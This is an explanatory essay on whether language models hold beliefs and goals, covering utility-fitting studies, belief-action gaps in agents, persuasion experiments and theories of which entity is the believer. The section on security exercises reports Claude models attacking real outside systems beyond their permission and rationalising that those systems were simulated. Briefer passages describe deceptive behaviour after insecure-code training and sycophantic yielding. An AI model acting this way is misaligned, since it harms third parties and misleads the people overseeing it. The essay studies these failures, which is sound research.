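An agent arranging a garden lunch for Friday isn't asked for the probability of rain, so it has to notice that the weather matters and decide whether to look up the forecast. If on Monday it finds a 60 per cent chance of rain for Friday, it has to use that estimate when it books a table on Tuesday and revise it if the forecast changes on Thursday. A model could give 16 consistent answers about Friday's weather and still, when working as an agent, book the garden without checking the forecast.

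## Goals and the step from belief to action in agents

If the lunch agent's goals changed with every rewording of its instructions, we could know all its beliefs about the weather and still not know which table it would book. We therefore need to know whether language models have goals, or at least preferences, that are stable enough to combine with beliefs to predict actions.

### Fitting utilities to a model's choices

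Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for such preferences in 23 models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked each model which of two it would prefer, requiring it to answer "A" or "B". They asked about each pair in both orders and then fitted a utility to every outcome.

Because answers vary between runs, they treated the utility of an outcome x as a random quantity with an average μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which measures how much it fluctuates. The model then chooses x over y with probability

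P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

Φ turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 0.5. For example, if the averages differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model chooses the outcome with the higher average 84 per cent of the time.

If a model chose haphazardly, utilities fitted to some of its choices would not predict the others. The predictions became more accurate as models grew larger. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of random triples of outcomes formed a cycle like the earlier one between tea, coffee and cocoa. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average value of its outcomes, weighted by probability, as expected utility theory requires. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

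Mazeika and colleagues concluded that models have value systems, including some that nobody intended. They calculated from GPT-4o's choices between different numbers of lives that it would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan.

*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) later challenged the forced choices by letting GPT-4o give a neutral answer. The model then valued lives equally regardless of nationality, but without the neutral option it ranked the countries again. A forced choice can make a habit of breaking ties look like a preference. Someone who always takes the left-hand of two identical cans is consistent, but she would make no effort to get that can instead of the other. The neutral answers don't settle whether the model has a preference, since post-training may have taught it to say that all lives are equal.

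Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) showed in *Mind the Gap* that the measured agreement between a model's stated values and its choices depends heavily on which answers it is allowed to give. They asked 24 models to compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, in the abstract. They then gave the models 3,000 dilemmas in which different actions served different values, and compared the two resulting rankings. For one large Llama model, the correlation between the rankings was about 0.2 when it had to choose a side every time. The correlation rose to about 0.7 when the model could answer "equal" or "depends" to the abstract questions, which removed its weakest preferences from the ranking. When models could also give these answers in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them, because they made too few definite choices to produce a reliable ranking.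 Including a model's own stated ranking in its instructions did not reliably make its choices match that ranking.

### Choices with consequences

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which their choices show. Several studies have used "revealed preferences" for choices in imaginary situations. In *Alignment Revisited* (2025), for example, Gu, Wang and Han asked models about a moral principle and then told them that they controlled a runaway trolley, but both answers were about something that would not happen.

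In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between tasks and then start on the one they chose. The models picked the shorter of two versions of a task more often when the work was tedious, such as putting words in alphabetical order, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. This difference was larger in more capable models, which also had fewer cycles in their preferences. All 20 tended to avoid questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. A model would typically choose its favourite type of question over its least favourite about 97 per cent of the time, and the models ranked the types similarly.

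The researchers built nearly all the models' favourite questions from what models write when free to write anything. A model that tends to write about a subject and also picks questions about it may just be showing the same tendency twice. A desire should also lead the model to do quite different things, depending on what it believes will satisfy the desire.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this further requirement. They first repeated the earlier method with seven models, using outcomes such as saving the lives of people of a given nationality or adopting a policy. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices left out of the fit. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition, and told each model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry won.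 The model had ranked some of these outcomes high and others low. Other models judged the entries without knowing which outcome was at stake.

If the models wanted the outcomes they had ranked high, they should have written better when those outcomes depended on their writing. The judges preferred the entry tied to the high-ranked outcome 51.2 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could write better, because the judges preferred the entry written with an added plea for a strong effort 76.8 per cent of the time.

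This result fits the view that the rankings were only dispositions to answer a certain kind of question. But a model that doubted the sponsor existed would also have no reason to try harder, however much it wanted the outcome. Similarly, the models that declined too few questions in the earlier experiments may not have cared about imaginary penalties. Zhou and Ackerman did find that entries written for a harmful cause were worse, winning only 40.5 per cent of comparisons with entries written for no cause, so the models did not ignore the sponsor altogether. But this reaction might be a habit from post-training that involves no calculation about what the sponsor would do.

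An agent usually gets its goal from a user, so it doesn't need strong preferences about matters unrelated to its task, but it needs a consistent idea of what the user wants. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested this by having models judge how much a person would pay for various items. If someone would pay $30 for one item and $20 for another, she should be willing to pay $10 to exchange the second for the first. They found that no single utility function could faithfully summarise the models' judgments. An agent that relies on such judgments could therefore make inconsistent choices even if it has accurate beliefs and is trying to help.

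### A grid with a key and a door

When an agent does something unhelpful, it may have a false belief, a strange preference, or good beliefs and preferences that it failed to act on. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure these three causes separately in a setting where they knew the best move at every step.

Their agent, the open model gpt-oss-20b, had to cross a 9 × 9 grid drawn in text, pick up a key, go through a locked door and reach a goal square. The grid had 39 walkable squares and, counting the key and the door, 142 possible states. At every step the agent saw the whole map and whether it had the key, but none of its earlier moves. It reasoned in writing and then moved left, right, up or down. The researchers recorded 200 attempts, totalling 3,194 decisions. For comparison, they also made the model choose a move at each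 step without reasoning.

To estimate the agent's beliefs, the researchers trained probes to predict its position, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. They trained one set of probes on activations from the end of the prompt and another on activations from the end of the reasoning. Together, the three probes in each set gave a probability for each of the 142 states. In states not seen in training, the key and door probes were perfectly accurate before reasoning and almost 90 per cent accurate after it. The position probe identified the exact square 34.8 per cent of the time before reasoning and 13.1 per cent after, compared with 2.6 per cent for guessing.

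They used inverse reinforcement learning to estimate the agent's preferences. They computed a value for each state from the model's activations and adjusted these values until the moves the agent chose tended to lead to the next state with the highest value. They did this separately for moves made with and without reasoning.

### Splitting the regret

With these two estimates, Okcu and colleagues could calculate what a move cost the agent by its own lights. Let Q(s, a) be the value of the state that move a leads to from state s, and let E be the average over all states, weighted by the agent's estimated credences. The expected regret of a move a is

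Δ = E[max_b Q(s, b)] − E[Q(s, a)]

Here max_b means the highest value that any move b would give. The regret compares the agent's move with what it could achieve if it knew exactly where it was. It has two parts:

R = max_b E[Q(s, b)] − E[Q(s, a)]

I = E[max_b Q(s, b)] − max_b E[Q(s, b)]

R is the belief-action gap, the value the agent loses by not taking the best move according to its estimated beliefs and preferences. I is the value of the missing information, which even a perfectly consistent agent would lose by not knowing its state. R and I always add up to Δ.

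Suppose the agent could be in either of two states, and only two moves are worth considering:

| | credence | value of moving up | value of moving right | value of the better move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| state 1 | 0.7 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| state 2 | 0.3 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| weighted average | | 2.8 | 2.2 | 4.3 |

The agent should move up, given its beliefs. If it moves right, the gap R is 2.8 − 2.2 = 0.6. The missing information is worth 4.3 − 2.8 = 1.5, since an agent that knew its state would move up in state 1 and right in state 2. The total regret is the sum, 2.1. If the agent is in fact in state 2, moving right was the best move, but the gap is still 0.6 because it measures whether a move suits the agent's beliefs.

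The table gives the averages for the real agent. Entropy measures how spread out the credences are, so a higher number means more uncertainty.

| | all decisions, before reasoning | all decisions, after reasoning | new states, before reasoning | new states, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| expected regret Δ | 0.681 | 0.582 | 0.700 | 0.670 |
| belief-action gap R | 0.467 | 0.268 | 0.316 | 0.199 |
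| value of missing information I | 0.214 | 0.314 | 0.384 | 0.472 |
| entropy of the decoded beliefs | 1.494 | 2.085 | 2.788 | 3.020 |

The gap shrank by more than 40 per cent after reasoning, while the decoded beliefs became less certain. So greater certainty about location does not explain why the agent's moves became more consistent. Errors in the probes do not explain the change either, because the gap shrank by a similar proportion in the 2,465 decisions where every probe was right both before and after reasoning.

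Uncertainty may have risen because the activations had more to do with the chosen move than with the map by the end of the agent's reasoning, not because the agent became less sure. When the researchers asked the model directly, at different points in its reasoning, about nearby walls, the key and the door, its answers became slightly more certain around the time it settled on a move.

A more serious difficulty is that the fitted values predicted only 29.2 per cent of the agent's moves in new states before reasoning and 45.2 per cent after it. Random guessing among the four moves would get 25 per cent. A large gap may therefore mean that the agent acted against its preferences, or that the researchers estimated its preferences badly. Armstrong and Mindermann's result implies that researchers cannot tell which from the moves alone.

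The values also mix desires with beliefs. The agent presumably values a particular square only because it is on the way to the key, which the agent has to work out. If it misjudges the route, the method will record an odd preference or a large gap, even though the error was in the agent's belief about how to reach the key.

### What changes the agent's mind

Okcu and colleagues also stopped the model at many points in its reasoning and made it choose a move. On average, it settled on its final choice about halfway through, after changing its preferred move six times. These changes rarely came with a correction in its beliefs, since only 14 of the 682 coincided with a change in whether its answers about walls, the key and the door were right. In 66 of the 161 cases where it switched from a best move to a worse one, all of those answers were correct throughout.

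This may not be a failure to act on belief, though it looks like one, because the questions covered only the agent's immediate surroundings. The practical syllogism needs a belief about means, in this case about which way was shorter, and none of the questions covered that. The agent could have changed its mind about the route while still being right about every wall.

Changing the written reasoning strongly affected the model's choice of move. When the researchers combined the map from one decision with part of the reasoning from another, the model gave a probability of about 0.6 to 0.67 to the move that suited the borrowed reasoning, and less than 0.17 to the move it had originally made on that map. Adding a single sentence asserting that the model's second choice was the correct move usually made it switch. It switched every time when it had given its original move a probability below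 0.7, and 62.5 per cent of the time when that probability was at least 0.95. Adding a neutral sentence changed its choice in fewer than 10 per cent of cases.

Changing activations had much less effect. The researchers chose a place in the network where they could read fairly accurately how decided the model was. Adding a direction associated with a particular move produced that move only 3.6 per cent of the time, no more often than adding a random direction of the same size. Replacing all the activations for the last 12 tokens of reasoning with those from another decision worked in 20.8 per cent of cases.

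These edits targeted the agent's choice of move, not the beliefs the probes had read. To test whether the agent used its belief about the door, the researchers would have needed to make "the door is open" register as false and see whether the agent went back for the key.

All these results come from one fairly small model on one layout, where the outcome of every move was certain. They show how to distinguish the ways an agent can fail, but not how often larger agents fail in each way.

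### Knowing the better action and not taking it

In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) had the agent write down what it knew, which researchers had to infer in the grid experiments. The agent pressed buttons that gave different random rewards, and tried to collect as much as possible in 50 presses. A good strategy has to balance pressing the button that has given the best rewards so far against trying others that might be better. One standard method is to score each button by its average reward plus a bonus that is larger the less often the agent has tried it, and always press the button with the highest score.

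The researchers told Gemma 2 27B to write out this method, calculate the scores and act on them. It identified the right button in 87 per cent of its calculations. But when its calculation was correct, it pressed the right button only 21 per cent of the time. In 58 per cent of cases it made the greedy choice, the best-scoring button among those it had already tried. The model's conclusion was in the same conversation as its choice, so a difference between two conversations can't explain the mismatch.

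This resembles weakness of will, but the model may never have judged that the right button was better. It had only calculated what a formula recommended. Another result from the study supports this reading, since the same model did almost as well as the standard method when the researchers made the agent try every button at the start. The model could act on what it had learned about payouts but had difficulty pressing a button it had not yet tried.

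Schmied and colleagues then trained smaller versions of the model, with 2 and 9 billion weights, by rewarding them for reasoning that led to high payouts. Both lost less money, and the smaller one tried 12 per cent more of the buttons. The researchers say that training narrowed the gap between knowing and doing, but they measured that gap in the 27-billion-weight model, which they did not train, and their main results include no before-and-after figure for it. Their evidence shows that training produced better choices, but not that the trained models acted on correct calculations more often.

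### A false belief or a convenient one

A real case shows why it matters which explanation is right. During several security exercises, a configuration error connected Anthropic's Claude models to the real internet, although their prompts said they had no internet access. The models acted against outside systems unrelated to the exercises. In July 2026, Anthropic said they appeared to have done this because they believed those systems were part of a simulation. In a longer assessment in September, it withdrew that explanation, which had relied on what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

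July's account is an ordinary belief-desire explanation, in which the models wanted to complete the exercise, did not want to harm anyone, and falsely believed that nothing they could reach was real. Like the driver who sees puddles on a hot, dry road, they had some reason to discount evidence against this belief, because the prompt had stated it and many of their training environments really were simulations.

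The rival explanation is that the models' goal of finishing the task shaped what they wrote about the evidence. On this view, their statements that everything was simulated served to justify their actions but did not cause them. Anthropic found signs of this in the most serious case, which involved Claude Mythos 5, and called it biased reasoning.

One sign was that separate copies of the model, shown each piece of evidence on its own, judged 79 per cent of it to come from real systems. During the exercise, the model had clearly treated evidence as real in only three instances, about 1 per cent. But the copies had not seen the earlier context, including the statement that there was no internet access, so they had less reason to doubt that the evidence was real. A fairer comparison would give the copies the same context but no task to finish.

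The researchers also edited the evidence and ran the model again from the same point. In one test, signs that the environment was real raised the share of runs in which the model said it might be real from about 11 to 88 per cent, but the model went ahead in about 45 per cent of runs either way. When the output included a line stating outright that the system was on the public internet, the model never continued by the original route, although in 22 per cent of runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

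Doubt about whether anything was real did not stop the model, which suggests that it was not acting only because it was sure that nothing was. A belief-desire explanation can still account for this by attributing a different desire to the model. An agent that cares little about harming strangers may continue until it is nearly certain that they are real. Anthropic identified such recklessness as a second problem, alongside biased reasoning.

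The model's answers to follow-up questions are harder to explain without rationalisation. When it admitted some chance of real harm, the researchers asked why it was continuing. In 56 per cent of these cases it took back the admission and said the environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or limited what it was doing in only 7 per cent. In one exchange it lowered its estimate from 5 per cent to 1 or 2 per cent after being asked to defend its actions, though it had received no new evidence. Its activations gave some further hints of unspoken doubt, but Anthropic regards these as weak evidence because the tools that translate activations into words can produce false descriptions.

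Other models in the assessment fit the belief-desire pattern better. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but wrote that the company was part of the exercise. Further evidence that the company was real made almost no difference, and the model still continued in about two-thirds of runs. A notice that access was not permitted reduced this to 23 per cent. The model's actions apparently depended on whether it believed it had permission.

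Researchers could test whether a model holds a false belief by mistake or because it is convenient. They could give copies of the model the same background and the same ambiguous evidence, but set up the task so that only some copies can finish it without touching outside systems. If the goal does not affect how the model reads the evidence, both groups should be equally likely to conclude that the environment is simulated. If the model is rationalising, the copies that must touch outside systems to finish should reach that conclusion more often. Recklessness needs a separate test, in which researchers tell the model the probability that a system is real, vary the harm at stake, and see when the model stops.

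Anthropic ran part of such an experiment with an internal research model that had lost contact with its assigned target. When the instructions allowed the model to abandon an impossible task without penalty, it gave up within four turns of losing contact in every run. The researchers recorded whether it gave up, but not whether this permission also changed how it interpreted the evidence.

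## How stable the beliefs are, and which entity holds them

We attribute beliefs because one belief helps to explain many answers and actions. The objection from instability is that a state that lasts only until the next question can't do that. Suppose the agent arranging the garden lunch says that Friday will be wet, then says it will be dry when we reword the question, then agrees that it will be wet when the host insists on rain. If the agent then books an indoor table, a belief in rain seems a poor explanation, because the agent was just as ready to say the opposite.

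### Noise, pressure and evidence

A language model's answer can change by chance, because the model samples its tokens. If it answers "wet" in only six out of ten identical conversations, a different answer to a reworded question is almost no evidence that the rewording had an effect. Researchers therefore have to repeat the same question before they compare it with another version.

An answer can also change because someone keeps pushing without offering new evidence, as when a host says for the third time that it will surely rain. Or the agent may have learned something, such as Thursday's revised forecast, in which case its belief should change from what it was on Monday.

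Pressure and evidence are hard to separate because disagreement can itself be evidence. The user who told ChatGPT that Gareth Evans wrote *The Varieties of Reference* offered no proof, but people who bother to correct such a detail are often right. Researchers could vary how reliable the speaker is and, separately, how often she repeats herself. The model is responding to evidence if its answer depends on her reliability, and to pressure if it depends on her repetition. In the earlier experiment on the capital of France, a false claim had more influence when it came from an encyclopedia than from an anonymous post, so models are somewhat sensitive to reliability.

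Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) review several studies of such changes in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* Moore and colleagues reworded, translated and reformatted questions, and found that models were reasonably consistent on simple factual topics but less so on controversial ones. Sharma and colleagues found that models tend to agree with whatever position a user expresses, probably because the people who rated their answers during training preferred agreement. Wilie and colleagues found that even large models scored near chance on structured tests of belief revision. The models sometimes changed an answer too readily and sometimes kept one they should have changed.

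### Arguing a model out of 2 + 2 = 4

Sokol and colleagues then tested whether models have core beliefs, which are beliefs that many others depend on. A belief can be certain without being core. You may be certain of what you had for breakfast, but being wrong about it would change few of your other beliefs. An example of a core belief is 2 + 2 = 4, because giving it up would undermine all counting and measurement.

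The researchers tried to persuade eight models available in October 2025, and eight successors available in February 2026, of five false claims: that 2 + 2 = 5, that the Earth is flat, that evolution is false, that the Moon landing was fake and that Barcelona is the capital of Spain. Each conversation had 20 turns, each with a different strategy. Some strategies appealed to friendship or trust, some questioned whether a language model can know anything, and others exploited the model's earlier concessions or criticised its way of arguing. None offered evidence about the claim itself.

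The researchers ran each conversation five times. They counted a model as giving way at a turn if, in at least one run, it endorsed the false claim or stopped endorsing the true one. They did not count answers the model explicitly presented as hypothetical.

Every model eventually gave way, the October models usually within three to eight turns. Some of the February models resisted appeals to friendship but gave way to arguments about their own limits. Typically, a model first conceded that its confidence only reflected patterns in its training data, then conceded the same about the particular fact, and finally stopped asserting it.

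This is good evidence that no tested fact was completely safe from argument. It is weaker evidence of how often models give way, since one run in five was enough to count as giving way, and suspending judgement counted the same as saying that the Earth is flat. Sokol and colleagues did not test people with the same 20 turns. They point out that no model that gave way kept the belief while admitting that it couldn't answer the argument, but a model that did this would not have counted as giving way.

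It is also unclear whether the models changed their beliefs or only what they said. One DeepSeek model, asked to take a risk "just between us", replied that it had nothing left to hide behind and that the Earth is flat. GPT-4o also agreed that the Earth is flat, then described ships that recede without dipping below the horizon and a sun that circles overhead. The new claim affected what GPT-4o wrote next, but a novelist could write the same passage without believing it. A better test would be to ask the model, right after it agreed, to plan the shortest flight from London to Tokyo. If it still used a round Earth, it would still have the functional belief that the Earth is round, despite what it had said.

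### Stability among a model's other beliefs

A model's belief can also be fragile because of other things the model accepts. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) gives the example of a model that assigns equal probability to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" but also regards "Oslo is in Sweden" as a live possibility. Its belief about Oslo is then less secure than its belief about Paris.

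Their measure adapts a condition proposed by the philosopher Hannes Leitgeb. A simpler view, the Lockean thesis, is that believing something means having a credence in it above some threshold t. Leitgeb added that the credence must stay above the threshold when we suppose any other proposition that the person does not disbelieve:

P is stable if Pr(P | x) > t for every x, other than P, that the agent does not disbelieve.

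Here Pr(P | x) is the probability of P given x. The condition helps to explain why someone with one of 10,000 lottery tickets may not flatly believe that she will lose. Suppose her threshold for belief is 0.999. Her credence that she will lose is 0.9999, which is high enough. But her credence that the winning ticket is outside a particular hundred that includes hers is only 0.99, so she does not disbelieve that it is in that hundred. If she supposes that it is, her credence in losing falls to 0.99, which is below the threshold.

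Leitgeb's condition treats a belief that fails for one x in a thousand the same as a belief that fails for all of them. Dies and colleagues therefore use the share of propositions that leave the belief above the threshold:

γ(P) = (number of x for which Pr(P | x) > t) / (number of x)

As before, x ranges over everything other than P that the model does not disbelieve. Suppose the threshold is 0.40, P is "Oslo is in Norway", and there are only four such propositions:

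| x | model's attitude to x | probability of P given x | above 0.40? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | believes | 0.91 | yes |
| Surat is in India | believes | 0.88 | yes |
| Norminsk is in Jamoates (both invented) | suspends judgement | 0.62 | yes |
| Oslo is in Sweden | suspends judgement | 0.22 | no |

Three of the four leave P above the threshold, so γ(P) is 3/4, or 0.75. By Leitgeb's original condition, P is simply unstable.

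Dies and colleagues got these numbers from a real model using the three-way probe that Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad developed. The probe's most likely label for a statement determines whether the model counts as believing it, disbelieving it or suspending judgement. The threshold is the lowest probability of "true" among the statements that count as beliefs. To get the conditional probabilities, Dies and colleagues trained a second probe on sentences of the form "Given x, P".

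They tested 12 open models with 3 to 72 billion weights, released between February 2024 and March 2025. They averaged γ over each model's beliefs, and the median of the 12 averages was 0.88 for the locations of cities, 0.71 for what medicines treat and 0.74 for the meanings of words. Larger models were not consistently more stable.

A belief's probability accounted for less than half of the variation in its stability. The same statements also tended to be unusually stable or fragile across different models, even after the researchers allowed for that probability. This may reflect how the models' beliefs fit together, or just something about the statements or the probes.

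These scores depend on how accurate the probes are. When Dies and colleagues estimated the conditional probabilities in another way, the scores moved much closer to 1, although the beliefs ranked in a similar order. The researchers also based the training labels for "Given x, P" only on whether x and P were each true, false or neither, and ignored whether x was relevant to P. A low score therefore need not mean that a belief conflicts with the model's other beliefs.

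The researchers also checked the measure against behaviour. They paired beliefs that had similar probabilities but different stability, and asked the model whether each statement was true. They then challenged it three times with remarks such as "Are you sure about that?" After each challenge they recorded the probability of the model's original answer, and they averaged the size of the changes from one reading to the next. If the probability went from 0.95 to 0.90, then 0.80, then 0.85, the average change would be (0.05 + 0.10 + 0.05)/3, or about 0.07.

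The less stable belief moved more, on average, in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject. But the typical difference was only one to three percentage points, and the uncertainty interval excluded zero in the expected direction in only 11 combinations. Shifts towards the original answer also counted as movement, so the result does not show how often models yielded to pressure. The stability measure seems to capture something about how beliefs respond to pressure, but it is too imprecise to predict whether a model will keep a particular belief.

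### One believer or many

In reply to the objection from instability, a commenter on the blog pauldfr argues that we should attribute beliefs to separate agents, roughly one per conversation, rather than look for a single set of beliefs for the whole model. On this view, if the system says "wet" in one conversation and "dry" in another, two agents disagree and neither has changed its mind.

This reply can't explain reversals within a conversation, such as those that Sokol and colleagues produced, unless we also divide a single conversation among several believers. But if we introduced a new believer whenever an answer changed, no system could be inconsistent, and we couldn't use its beliefs to predict anything. We therefore need a way to tell believers apart that doesn't depend on the answers we are trying to explain.

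Beckmann and Butlin (2026) compare the main candidates in *Where is the Mind?*:

| Candidate | What the believer is | How long it can last |
|---|---|---|
| model | the trained weights | as long as those weights are in use |
| hardware | the particular chips that run the model | as long as they run it |
| instance | the weights running on one context | one conversation with one model |
| thread | successive instances that take over a conversation from one another | one conversation, even if the model changes |
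| persona within an instance | the part of an instance in which one character is active | until the character changes |
| persona across instances | the mechanisms in a model that produce one character | as long as the model can produce it |

The hardware is the easiest candidate to rule out as the holder of the beliefs, because successive replies in one conversation may come from computers in New York, Texas and California, and a single chip can process many conversations at once. But a believer doesn't have to be a single piece of hardware. The forum post *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* compares a conversation partner to an online shopping cart, which keeps its contents even though many machines maintain it.

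### The model

Treating the model as the believer explains why its answers in separate conversations often agree, as they did when Smolin and Wilder asked the best models 16 questions about the same case. If each conversation had its own believer, 16 believers would have agreed because they had the same weights, so it is simpler to say that the model has a standing belief. It is also simpler to say this about the false facts that Slocum and colleagues implanted by training, which affected the model's answers in new conversations.

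David Chalmers rejects the model as the holder of beliefs because it is an abstract function, does not change during a conversation, and behaves too differently in different contexts for one set of beliefs to fit. These are strong reasons not to attribute every belief to the model. If a thousand instances each have a different forecast in their context, the model does not believe any of the forecasts. But the objections are weaker for general knowledge that nearly all the instances share, such as the fact that rain spoils garden lunches.

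### The instance or the thread

Instances are better candidates for beliefs about Friday's weather. Attributing beliefs to instances also fits the earlier experiment, in which a model's probabilities depended partly on the reasoning it had just written. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman favour instances in *What Does ChatGPT Want?* (2025). As interpretationists, they look for the entity whose behaviour we can predict accurately and without too much effort from a fairly simple set of beliefs and desires. They propose that an instance wants to be helpful, honest and harmless, and to achieve any goals its prompt gives it.

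Their scheme suggests another explanation of why a model might agree that the Earth is flat. The instance may still believe that the Earth is round, but want to please the user more than it wants to be honest. Like any appeal to a conflicting desire, this explanation needs a separate test, such as asking the instance to plan the flight from London to Tokyo.

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers attributes quasi-beliefs to virtual entities, each tied to the thread of memory that runs through a conversation. A thread can span more than one model instance, because a service may switch models partway through, for example to send a hard question to a slower reasoning model. Chalmers thinks the user is still talking to the same entity after such a switch, whereas Beckmann and Butlin think one mind has replaced another.

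The argument depends on how attention works. As a model processes each token, it stores numbers that attention can use later. In one experiment, Claude had to write a line that rhymed with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". A pattern of activation for "rabbit" appeared before Claude began the line, and it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit." If another model took over after "His hunger", it would receive those words but not the stored numbers. It would have to process the text from the start with its own weights, and might plan to end on "habit" instead.

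Jonathan Birch doubts that even one instance persists in the relevant sense. He argues that a transcript and a set of weights are too little to connect one step of a conversation to the next, and calls the lasting conversation partner an illusion. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the connections are much richer than the transcript. In Llama 3 70B, the prediction at token 101 can draw on the previous 100 tokens through 8 attention mechanisms in each of 80 layers, which makes 64,000 connections. But the model can recompute the numbers stored for those tokens almost exactly from the transcript, as services often do when they move a conversation to another computer. The transcript and the weights therefore seem to be enough to preserve a functional belief, whether or not they are enough for a lasting mind.

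Memory files give us a reason to attribute beliefs to threads rather than instances. The lunch agent might save a forecast on Monday and read it in a new session on Tuesday. We could say that Tuesday's instance learns the forecast from another believer's note or, if we extend threads to include memory files, that one believer remembers it. The second description is more natural when the agent treats the note as its own record and continues with the same plan. But a thread can include models that would draw different conclusions from the same text, so we can't assume that a belief survives every switch between models.

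### The persona

A thread or an instance can also change character. Beckmann and Butlin define a persona as a stable, recognisable pattern of dispositions that we can interpret as a character with fairly coherent beliefs and values. Persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits, provide some of the evidence that personas have a basis inside the network. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* describes a method that takes the name and description of a trait, such as "evil", and finds the pattern of activity that controls it.

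These directions help explain a surprising effect of training. Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and it then gave hostile or deceptive answers to half of their test questions, which were unrelated to code. A version trained on secure code gave no such answers. Later studies found that such training moves a model along a direction for an "evil" or "toxic" character, which affects its answers on many subjects.

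In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Christina Lu and colleagues had three models play 275 roles, from librarian to ghost. The resulting activations differed mainly in how close each role was to the usual helpful assistant. In one long conversation, a user kept asking a model about its own experience. The model's activations moved steadily away from the assistant, and it began to say that it was conscious. When the researchers kept the activations from moving too far, the model no longer said this.

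Beckmann and Butlin took a conversation of this kind and changed only the numbers that the model had stored while writing its earlier replies, shifting them towards the assistant. When asked "Who are you?" ten times, the original model always called itself a "ghost in the machine", while the altered one always called itself a "language model". This is a small, preliminary experiment, but it suggests that a character persists partly because the model attends to its own earlier activations.

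If we treat each persona within an instance as a separate believer, we can explain some reversals in long conversations without attributing contradictory beliefs to any one believer. We can also use the activations instead of the answers to find the boundary between believers. A drawback is that the new believer starts with access to everything its predecessor learned, including the user's name and the forecast. People can change character without becoming someone else. Phineas Gage, a railway worker, became impulsive and irreverent after an iron rod passed through his brain, but we usually describe him as the same man with a new personality. We could likewise describe an instance as a single believer whose character has changed.

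Beckmann and Butlin also consider treating a persona as one believer across all the conversations in which it appears. If a user loses her account and later coaxes the same character out of the same model, it is natural to say she has found it again. But the character remembers nothing about her, and two copies can believe contradictory things because different users have told them different things. They compare this to a person who believes different things at different times. The comparison does not help us predict which table a copy will book, since that depends on the forecast in its own context.

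Both persona views work best if personas have clear boundaries, but there is limited evidence that they do. The helpful assistant and the "evil" character seem to be states that models settle into, but Lu and colleagues studied only three fairly small models. No one has shown that a model changes persona when it yields to pressure to deny that 2 + 2 = 4.

### Playing a role

Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds proposed in *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023) that we think of a chatbot as playing a character. In their example, the game of twenty questions, a person picks an object and keeps to it. A language model may reply that it has picked one, but if we regenerate its final answer, the new answer may name a different object that also fits the earlier replies. The model was only playing the part of someone who had picked an object, without having picked one itself.

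On the role-play view, beliefs belong to the character, as Hamlet believes his uncle is a murderer. This explains the dramatic tone of the flat-Earth conversations, because the user had set up a scene about trust and the models continued it. A role can last for a few sentences or a whole conversation, and nothing has to remain when it ends. Like other appeals to pretence, the view has trouble explaining action, because we still need to know which states led an agent to book a particular table.

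There is some evidence that roles and personas affect a model differently. Beckmann and Butlin cite a 2026 study by Sturgeon and colleagues in which models' internal representations of truth stayed largely the same while the models convincingly played historical figures. Training that produced an "evil" persona changed those representations more broadly. Researchers could therefore read a model's activations just before and after it agreed that the Earth is flat. If the activations still represented the round Earth as true, the model was probably playing a role.

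*Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* reports that models encode the same trait, such as assertiveness, differently under different personas. A probe trained on a model's usual assistant persona may therefore be wrong when the model has moved away from that persona, so researchers would need to check that the probe still works.

### How long a belief has to last

To guide an action, a belief has to last from when the agent first relies on it until the last step that depends on it, unless evidence changes it sooner. This can be brief. The delivery robot's belief that corridor A was open guided one movement, and the robot deleted it as soon as it saw the barrier. If an agent looks up the forecast and immediately books a table, its belief about the weather needs to last only two steps, so it can guide the booking even if the agent would give it up after eight turns of argument.

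Longer plans need beliefs that are more stable. Suppose the lunch agent expects rain, books the indoor table on Tuesday and is due to confirm it on Thursday. The restaurant would rather seat the party in the garden, and its chatbot may say several times that the weather will be lovely. If the lunch agent gives in, its belief lasted long enough to make the booking but not to keep it. We could run the same exchange with a revised forecast of sunshine in place of the chatbot's assurances. An agent with a stable belief that responds to evidence would move the lunch to the garden because of the forecast, but not because of the assurances.
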